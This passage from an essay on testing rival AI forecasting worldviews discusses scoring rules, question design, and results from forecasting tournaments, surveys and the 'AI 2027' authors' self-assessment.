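Narayanan and Kapoor make the more basic objection that scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the "AI 2027" writers' worldview. Those writers often ask them what the world will look like in 2027, and they reply that it will look much like 2025. The writers then ask about 2035 or 2045 and treat the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness.

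Someone who can predict AI's abilities can predict much of the future if those abilities mostly determine what happens, but the same AI could lead to very different futures if its effects depend on what companies, courts and voters choose to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people measure the present so badly that they often couldn't tell whether a prediction had come true. They doubt that we would necessarily know that someone had built AGI, even afterwards.

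But this argument is much weaker against a question about next year with a clear answer than against detailed stories about 2045, and Narayanan and Kapoor do make testable predictions. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of calculation, so a good team can already get close to the best accuracy that the available data allow. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

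A forecasting test needs a numerical threshold for "meaningfully" better, such as a Brier score 10% better on 200 questions. The human team should get only the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a team that could consult the competing AI could copy its answers and tie. Persuasion is harder to test because it would be unethical to talk people out of their savings for an experiment. Researchers could pay volunteers $20 and see whether an AI or a trained person persuades more of them to give it up, but the result may be weak evidence about larger sacrifices.

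### Can a refusal count as a wide distribution?

If an organiser assumes that people who won't forecast are just very uncertain and records a wide range for them, this can attribute to them a view they never expressed.

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor decline to forecast what share of US work hours will involve AI, and the organiser records a distribution spread evenly from 0% to 100% for them. That implies a 50% chance that the share is above half, which they would surely reject, since slow adoption is one of the things they are most confident about. If the true share is 8%, they get a terrible weighted interval score for an opinion they don't hold: 33.7, where lower is better, based on the recorded forecast's median and middle 50% interval. A forecast with a median of 6% and an interval from 4% to 9% would score 1.5.

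A wide distribution is a fair answer when someone doesn't know. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's social effects in three to five years are anyone's guess, so they could reasonably give a wide range for, say, how many people will have AI companions. If they object instead that a term like AGI is too vague, the organiser should rewrite the question. If they say the answer depends on what governments do, the organiser can ask for a probability under each policy.

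If a worldview's proponents still decline to answer a question, the simplest rule is to give them the baseline's forecast on it and publish how many questions they skipped. Skipping a question, however difficult, then neither raises nor lowers their score relative to the baseline.

### A sample round

Here is how one round might work, with invented questions and numbers. Everyone submits forecasts by the end of January 2027, and the questions resolve at the end of the year. The three worldviews are "explosion" (the "AI 2027" view), "normal technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor's view) and "bottleneck" (here, the view that people will limit the pace of research but businesses will adopt AI quickly). The baseline extends recent trends, with uncertainty based on how much each measure usually changes in a year.

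The table gives probabilities of "yes" if computing power keeps growing and nobody deliberately slows AI down.

| Question for 2027 (all numbers invented) | Explosion | Bottleneck | Normal technology | Trend baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI agents complete at least 8 of 10 week-long real-world jobs without help | 85% | 65% | 40% | 55% |
| Capability: AI beats a trained team by 10% on 200 geopolitical questions | 60% | 35% | 10% | 30% |
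| Adoption: the share of US work hours that involve AI doubles | 60% | 65% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: a quarter of US hospitals let AI make some treatment decisions without a doctor's approval | 15% | 20% | 3% | 5% |
| Research speed: the computing power needed for a fixed test score falls twice as fast as its 2020–25 average | 80% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Research speed: the three largest AI companies employ fewer human researchers than a year earlier | 45% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

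Suppose the agents complete the jobs, the fall in computing power doubles its pace, and the other four answers are "no". These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Questions | Explosion | Bottleneck | Normal technology | Trend baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Adoption | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Research speed | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
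| All six | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Explosion and normal technology are almost tied overall, but only because each did well where the other did badly. Someone who saw only the bottom row would miss the most interesting result, that research sped up while adoption didn't. Organisers should therefore publish scores by subject as well as the average. The average also depends on which questions are asked. With four adoption questions and one research question, normal technology would probably have won comfortably.

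### Choosing the conditions

Each worldview also has separate answers for different outside conditions, as in the COVID-19 scenario hub. One condition is whether the world's AI computing power grows at least half as fast as it did from 2024 to 2026. The other is whether there is a deliberate slowdown. The organisers could define this as a law or agreement that stops the largest companies from training models above a certain size for at least six months, so one company postponing one model wouldn't count.

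The slowdown condition is needed because even people who work together can leave unclear whether their forecasts allow for a slowdown. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they hadn't settled this, and that some of them had been assuming there would be no slowdown. They decided that from then on all their forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a treaty that halted training in 2027 wouldn't prove those forecasts wrong.

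Two conditions with two levels each make four scenarios, so each worldview gives 24 probabilities. Here are invented answers to the question about the computing power needed for a fixed test score:

| | No deliberate slowdown | Deliberate slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | Explosion 80%, bottleneck 25%, normal 20% | Explosion 40%, bottleneck 15%, normal 15% |
| Growth falls below half its recent rate | Explosion 60%, bottleneck 15%, normal 15% | Explosion 25%, bottleneck 5%, normal 5% |

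The organisers score only the scenario that happens. They publish its definition beforehand, so nobody can argue afterwards about which one that was.

The camps disagree, for example, about whether AI research automation will triple the pace of progress, so making that a third condition would remove the disagreement from the scores.

Suppose *M* is the disputed mechanism, a runaway research loop, and *E* is some later event, such as an AI that can do any office job. The probability of *E* is

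P(*E*) = P(*M*) × P(*E* if *M*) + P(not *M*) × P(*E* if not *M*)

Both camps say *E* has an 80% chance with the loop and a 10% chance without it. The explosion camp gives the loop a 70% chance, so its overall probability for *E* is 59%. The normal-technology camp gives the loop 5%, which makes its overall probability 13.5%. If the organisers ask for *E* without mentioning the loop, the scores will differ a lot. If they ask for *E* on the condition that the loop does or doesn't happen, the camps will give the same answer and get identical scores whatever happens, so the normal-technology camp loses no points for having called the loop very unlikely.

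In the pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, participants were asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the two groups' median probabilities of a threefold acceleration moved from 20% and 8% to 20.5% and 18%. Removing most of the disagreement in this way helps identify what people disagree about, but it leaves little to score. The groups still disagreed about disruption when they assumed the acceleration itself, perhaps partly because they imagined different things. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

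Computing growth is also partly in dispute. In GATE, automation increases output, which pays for more chips, so over ten years fast growth in computing power would partly result from the explosion. This matters less over one year, because companies plan data centres well in advance. A longer round should also collect each worldview's probabilities for the scenarios and score them separately.

### Who writes and settles the questions

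Each camp should propose some questions, since people tend to notice what their own worldview explains well. The other camps should then try to find an outcome that would leave the answer unclear. Once everyone accepts the wording, someone outside the camps should decide the answers, because participants would otherwise grade themselves.

Careful wording doesn't remove every misunderstanding. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute worked hard to define a threefold acceleration, but some participants' written reasons suggested they had understood it differently. A few practice questions about the past year would probably expose some of these misunderstandings before the deadline.

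Organisers also need questions whose answers could still surprise people. In the pilot, both groups thought it would tell them little if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. Many already expected AI to reach the top of that scale by 2027. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* why this keeps happening with benchmarks. A benchmark needs precise tasks that a computer can grade, and companies can train AI on tasks of this kind.

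Some measures change or disappear before a question resolves. METR updated its time-horizon test in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. After the update, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on METR's original estimate. A question about "METR's time horizon" could therefore have different answers on the old and new tests. Kokotajlo worried that METR might give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because each increase requires longer tasks and people to spend longer doing them. Each question should name the version of the measure, a substitute in case it disappears, and when the organisers will cancel the question.

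METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by comparing their work with and without it, but more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who benefited most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speedup too low.

### When only the companies know

The research-speed questions are the hardest to settle, because AI companies hold most of the evidence. A calculation from the August 2026 update shows how much this matters. Lifland and colleagues define uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up coding and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and full automation of coding at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

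The starting value for uplift is uncertain. METR's study suggested an uplift as low as 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in an internal survey.

| Uplift now | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 |

These dates differ by more than two and a half years because of a disagreement about the present, which the staff survey may not settle. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on such a survey. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk.

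An independent inspector with access to the company can do better, though outsiders then have to trust the inspector. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. A question could resolve according to METR's published estimate, but forecasters would then partly be predicting METR's judgement. Employees and people with friends at the company would also have an advantage unrelated to their worldview.

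Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and its effects. Third parties can use public sources to estimate some of these, such as the number of researchers and how companies divide their computing power. But companies would have to supply records of how researchers spend their time and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive figures confidentially, such as the share of research spending that goes on computing, and perhaps publish only industry totals. A total would be enough to settle a forecast about the industry without making any company's figure public.

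### What already exists

Organisers could build on several existing projects. The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of AI experts, so organisers wouldn't have to recruit forecasters from scratch. AI Digest has a 2026 forecasting survey. In January 2026, AI Futures Project invited its readers to predict that year's benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. Those topics cover much of what a round would need, but a survey of individuals tests worldviews only if respondents also say which causal claims they accept.

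CRUX could supply the capability questions. Kapoor and colleagues started it to test AI on long, messy real-world tasks. Its 17 members have a range of expectations about AI and include Narayanan and Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report on the CSET workshop. In the first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking the app's status.

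CRUX's tests are meant to show what AI can do at its best, so people may help when an agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a website's check that the visitor is human. Such help makes sense for an early warning, but a forecasting question needs to limit it. Each test is also a single attempt at a single task, so the invented round covered ten jobs. At $1,000 each, they would cost $10,000, which is cheap enough to repeat every year.

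## What has happened when AI worldviews were checked against events?

Nobody has run a round like the invented one, in which rival AI worldviews answer the same questions by the same deadline. Three exercises come close enough to be useful. A 2022 tournament compared specialists with superforecasters. A survey about the year 2025 mostly attracted people who expect human-level AI soon. In February 2026, two of the "AI 2027" writers graded their own scenario.

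### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked alone at first, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or specialists. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

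By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to four AI results. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
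| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress was much faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters were further off. If each row is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. The experts' forecast for Olympiad gold was almost the same as Christiano's 8%.

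Superforecasters had struggled to predict AI progress before. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from several groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

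Progress was fast on all four questions in the table, so anyone inclined to expect fast technical change would have done well on them, whatever their reasons. The specialists' better results may therefore not mean that they understood AI better. On two of the tournament's climate questions, progress was slower than both groups expected, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

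In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, so the experts were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Some of their success with AI may have come from a general optimism about technology that happened to match AI progress in those three years.

Across all 38 questions, the two types of forecaster were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the most accurate group would be at about the 57th percentile of the least accurate group. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

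Individual participants also failed to beat two formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or things that change slowly. This can't fully explain the AI results, since a forecast of no change would have missed every result in the table. The formulas' good average presumably came from other subjects, such as nuclear weapons. An average over so many subjects mostly measures accuracy on topics other than AI, so it is a poor way to compare AI worldviews.

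The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, and no evidence that it beat the trend.

The tournament grouped people by occupation, and an AI specialist could hold almost any view about takeoff, so it doesn't score worldviews. The institute also found that accuracy on these questions had almost no relation to how much long-run risk a person expected. The next large batch of questions is due to resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

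### Did people who expect AI sooner forecast better?

In AI Digest's survey, 421 people forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The survey came closer to a contest between worldviews because it also asked them when they expected human-level AI. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the answers.

The respondents were an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

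| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
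| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very accurate, but much of the apparent foresight on FrontierMath was a quick reaction to one piece of news. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards.

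The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents could also add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of these ranges contained the answer, compared with only 58% for revenue.

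Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so the question about it was never resolved.

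Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the five benchmarks, with a mean score of 0.059 against −0.014. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this big about 39% of the time. The data are also compatible with a small advantage for those who expected it by 2030.

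A tie was quite likely from the start. People with short timelines tended to forecast higher scores, for instance on FrontierMath. But the overall median there was almost exactly right, so a group somewhat above it and a group somewhat below it would have been about equally wrong. The groups also had fairly similar outlooks. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so most of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s, and hardly anyone in the comparison can have shared Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

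Epoch AI adds that people can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, and Lifland for much shorter ones. An important part of their disagreement is about how much progress towards human-level AI a benchmark score indicates. The comparison between early and late forecasters covered only the benchmarks, not revenue, where such a disagreement would be more likely to show.

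### How "AI 2027" graded itself

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Ten months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress in the areas they could measure was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

They got this number from what they call a pace multiplier, which is 1 if a measure improved exactly as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it improved half as fast. The results varied widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the real score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.

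The overall figure depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, while averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%.

Suppose, for example, that the seven computing predictions all score 1.0, meaning they are on pace, and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, all score 0.5. The average over predictions is 0.73. The average over the five categories is 0.6, because computing now counts once instead of seven times. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the second method because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Their reason is sensible, and the method gives them a lower score. But a scoring rule published with the scenario would have removed the need to choose a method later.

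Even the scenario's own prediction could be unclear. One measure was the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time. Progress on it was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the writers' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the published graph because readers saw it, while someone testing the theory behind it would probably use the corrected one.

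#### The research speed-up

This worldview's most important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research, received one of the lowest marks, 17%. In comments on Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, Lifland and Kokotajlo objected when Newman read this as a speed-up only 17% as large as predicted. Their accounts of what the number measures differ slightly, but both say it is so low because, after publishing the scenario, they lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025.

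As an invented example, suppose the writers believed in April 2025 that AI made research 1.20 times as fast, and predicted 1.40 by December. They later conclude that the correct figures were 1.05 for April and 1.22 for December.

| Starting point | Predicted rise | Rise by December | Share of the predicted pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Revised estimate, 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 85% |

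The same December can look like a near-total failure or a near success. Kokotajlo says the line has about the slope they expected but starts lower. He may well be right, but nobody can observe the speed-up directly. The writers estimated the starting point, re-estimated it, and then estimated the result, so the grade on this question largely compares their old opinions with their new ones.

They also judged the scenario's non-numerical predictions themselves, and thought most were on pace. They acknowledged that some were easy, such as a description of how companies train models that was already true at publication. They said the scenario missed in putting the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

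#### Why 65% isn't a proper score

The scenario gives levels and dates but no probabilities, which a proper scoring rule needs. If it had included a 20% probability of a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, the Brier penalty for a miss would be 0.04. With a probability of 90%, the penalty would be 0.81.

A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), gives probabilities only for when superhuman coders will arrive. Its two models gave median dates in 2027 and 2028, so nobody can grade these forecasts yet.

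The scenario was also faster than its writers expected real progress to be. Takeoff in the story begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months, at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028, so a multiplier below 1 was no great surprise to him.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also compared the scenario's predictions with other forecasts only on revenue and SWE-Bench Verified, using AI Digest's survey. Without knowing what someone else would have scored on the other questions, it is hard to tell whether 65% is good. "AI 2027" predicted revenue of $18 billion for the leading company alone, while the median survey respondent predicted $16 billion for three companies together. "AI 2027" was clearly closer, although it was published some months after the survey opened and so drew on more information. Both were too optimistic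 about SWE-Bench Verified.

### Which version gets the score?

The February grade soon went out of date. By the time Lifland and Kokotajlo replied to Newman, the leading companies' revenue was further ahead of the scenario, and their valuations had caught up.

The research speed-up changed much more. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, so the prediction that had looked weak in February now looked too cautious. METR's estimate was very uncertain, however. METR put Anthropic's overall pace at about twice the historical rate but said that anything from 1.3 to three times wouldn't be surprising.

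Meanwhile, the writers had moved their forecasts both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The last row is from the November 2026 update.

| When they said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
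| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when "AI 2027" came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across all the authors) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across all the authors) |

Some of these changes are reasonable responses to failed forecasts. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 partly after underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks that surprised the tournament's participants. The November update was much larger. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

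News reports made the earlier changes look bigger than they were. Several newspapers compared 2027, which had been the writers' single most likely year, with new dates that were medians or close to them. If someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to each of the next two years, and spreads the other 50% over the decades after that, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is the end of 2029. Kokotajlo's median moved later by between two and three years from April 2025 to January 2026.

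Choosing a version after the event would let a forecaster escape almost any bad score. Suppose someone gives these probabilities that AI will replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027:

| Forecast (all numbers invented) | Months it stood | Probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 9 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| January 2026 | 10 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
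| November 2026 | 14 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average, weighted by months | 33 | | 0.36 | 0.21 |

A supporter could quote the November forecast if the event happens and the January one if it doesn't, and claim an excellent score either way. The weighted average prevents this because it weights every forecast by how long it stood. The average also rewards people who change their minds early and in the right direction.

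That is enough to score a forecaster, but a worldview is harder to score. The "AI 2027" team kept its central claim about automated research through all these revisions. The scenario predicted the speed-up due to AI seen by November 2026 five months too late, and the team's August 2026 model gave that result a probability of less than 4%. A fair record would list both predictions with their dates. Averaging them into one score for "the explosion worldview" would hide that the team was closer before it became more cautious.

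### The prediction both camps shared

In Asterisk's November 2025 essay, both camps predicted that in early 2029 AIs "will not be able to independently discover new science". Both thought strong AGI probably wouldn't have arrived by then.

About a year later, AI was producing some of the most important mathematics in decades. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November 2026 that included a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and almost simultaneous proofs that separated major classes of algebraic problems. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, counts the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which is stronger than the original, among the results AI has recently proved.

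Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what "independently" means. Bauschard (2026) writes in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that the Riemann proof came from an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's model. VentureBeat reports that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If "independently" means that no human chooses the problem or suggests an approach, the proof doesn't count, and the prediction has more than two years left. But few human scientists are independent in that sense either, since most work on problems that someone else posed, with advice from colleagues.

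Another possible objection, that mathematics isn't science, seems rather weak. Most readers in 2025 would have taken the sentence to mean that AI wouldn't be making major discoveries by 2029, and on that reading the prediction failed more than two years early. The candidate theory of quantum gravity on VentureBeat's list would be science, but it doesn't answer the objection because it isn't yet a discovery.

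In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic would be when AI solved the great open problems of mathematics. He complains about people who now say nobody ever doubted it could. The essay's signers could have avoided this argument by specifying a test, such as whether an AI given only the statement of a well-known open problem could produce a correct proof.

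Both camps seem to have expected discovery to come with strong AGI or after it. In the same sentence, they predicted that people would still be doing most of the work in early 2029. In late 2026, people still have most of the jobs even though AI is proving famous conjectures, so the two developments that the signers grouped together can happen separately.

Comparing the two worldviews' scores would not have revealed this error. If each camp had given a 10% chance to AI making such discoveries by early 2029, both would now have a Brier penalty of 0.81, with no difference between them. A third forecaster who had said 50% would have a penalty of 0.25. Agreement between rivals is therefore a poor substitute for evidence, and a contest needs a baseline or outside forecasters to reveal errors the main competitors share.

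### Has anyone graded the other side?

Nobody seems to have published a similar grading of "AI as Normal Technology", probably mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains few predictions with dates and numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo could be shown wrong on SWE-Bench Verified because they had predicted a score of 85%. Narayanan and Kapoor made no comparable prediction that could be graded as right or wrong.

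The revenue figures can be read as evidence for or against a theory of slow adoption. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year and beat the forecasts of people who were already excited about AI, which looks bad for the theory. But the total of $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of the size of the US economy, which looks compatible with it. Newman argues that AI companies' revenue is extraordinarily high for such a young technology and extraordinarily low for one as capable as its benchmark scores suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably point to how low revenue is for the technology's apparent capability, and their critics to how high it is for the technology's age. If Narayanan and Kapoor had published a revenue range for 2025 in advance, readers could have used it to rule out one of these interpretations.

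## How much evidence does a better score give?

An average Brier score shows which of two worldviews forecast better, but not how far anyone should change their mind. The logarithmic score is more useful for that. It is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and a forecaster who gave 50% scores −1, one who gave 25% scores −2, and one who was certain and right scores 0.

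If worldview A gave 50% to the outcome and worldview B gave 25%, A is one bit ahead, and it also gave the outcome twice the probability. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so this always works:

log *P*(A) − log *P*(B) = log [*P*(A) / *P*(B)]

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, the probability of what happened under one worldview divided by its probability under the other. Scores add and ratios multiply across questions, so a total lead of 3 bits means a combined ratio of 8 to 1.

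Bayes' rule turns that ratio into a change of belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who considers normal technology three times as likely as an explosion starts at odds of 1 to 3 for the explosion. If the events that follow are six times as likely under the explosion view as under the normal technology view, the odds for the explosion rise to 2 to 1, or 67%.

Other proper scoring rules don't have this connection with Bayes' rule. Suppose an event happens that A gave 1% and B gave 0.1%. Their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, explain that replacing the logarithmic score with another proper score typically loses some information but makes the calculation easier or less sensitive to odd results.

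Christiano did this arithmetic before the Olympiad bet was settled. Gold would give Yudkowsky 1 bit, since his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. No gold would give Christiano about an eighth of a bit, since his 92% was slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, one commenter preferred to shift the odds between the two men to 1.05 to 1 after gold, instead of 2 to 1, which is a fourteenth of a bit. That preference is consistent with Bayes' rule, which compares two sets of probabilities but doesn't measure how well they represent the theories behind them.

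### One forecast at a time

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each probability takes the earlier answers into account. The chance of rain on both Monday and Tuesday is the chance of rain on Monday times the chance of rain on Tuesday *given* a wet Monday. For a series of outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, a worldview's overall probability is

*P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ given *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ given everything before it)

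The statistician Philip Dawid built a general method on this idea. He named it the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984). A forecaster looks at the results so far, gives a probability for the next one, is scored on what happens, and repeats the process. The judge considers only the forecasts the forecaster made and the outcomes that followed. According to Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, the difference in total logarithmic score is then the log likelihood ratio for the whole series, and it is meaningful even if none of the competing models is true.

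The Olympiad result shows why the order of events matters. As Epoch AI points out, Google announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think system had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. A forecaster who had kept updating would have found July's gold medal much less surprising than it would have seemed in 2022, because most of the evidence had arrived earlier, in smaller pieces. A judge can score the 2022 forecasts on the gold medal or the updated forecasts at each step, but counting both would use the same evidence twice.

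A theory can do well under the prequential approach without being true. Dawid gives the example of a series in which every observation is equally correlated with every other. However long the series gets, its average never settles on the true mean, yet forecasts of the next observation become very good. Similarly, if a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, you can learn to predict its next reading without ever learning the temperature. A worldview could also forecast benchmark scores well for years while being wrong about what drives them.

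### Is it 65 to 1 or 4 to 1?

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament make a good test case if we pretend that the experts and the superforecasters represent two worldviews. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters', using the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, gives ratios of 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for Olympiad gold. Their product is about 65 to 1, or 6 bits of evidence. Someone who began undecided would now be 98% sure of the experts' worldview.

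That is far too much. All the forecasts date from 2022, so nobody revised the rest after seeing the first surprise. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that may well have caused all four results.

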